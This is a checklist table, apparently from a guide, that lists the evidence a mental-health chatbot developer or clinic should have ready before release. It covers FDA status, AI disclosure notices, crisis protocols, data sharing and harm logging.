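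A developer can use this list before release, and a clinic can ask a supplier for the same evidence. The list doesn't replace a lawyer in each place where the product will be available.

| Question | Evidence to have ready |
|---|---|
| What is the product for? | One sentence that matches the adverts, the app store page and what sales staff tell customers |
| Does the chatbot keep to that sentence? | Transcripts in which testers ask "Are you a therapist?" and "Can you treat my depression?" |
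| What is its FDA status? | The authorisation itself, or a written reason why it doesn't need one. A place in a pilot or a faster review doesn't count. |
| Where are the users? | A dated list of the laws in each state and country, and a way to switch off features that are illegal there |
| Do users know that it is AI? | Notices at the start, after a week away (for Utah) and at least every three hours of continued use (for New York) |
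| Who should not use it? | Screening questions, and somewhere to send people who don't pass |
| What happens in a crisis? | A written protocol and the results of a recent test at night |
| Where does the data go? | A list of every company that receives it, and a ban on selling it or using it for adverts |
| What does the clinician do? | A named person who is responsible for each patient, and separate written consent for AI |
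| What if the model changes? | Notice from the supplier, and a rule that nobody releases the new version until it passes the safety tests again |
| Who records harm? | A log that includes people who stopped using the product, and someone with the authority to withdraw it |
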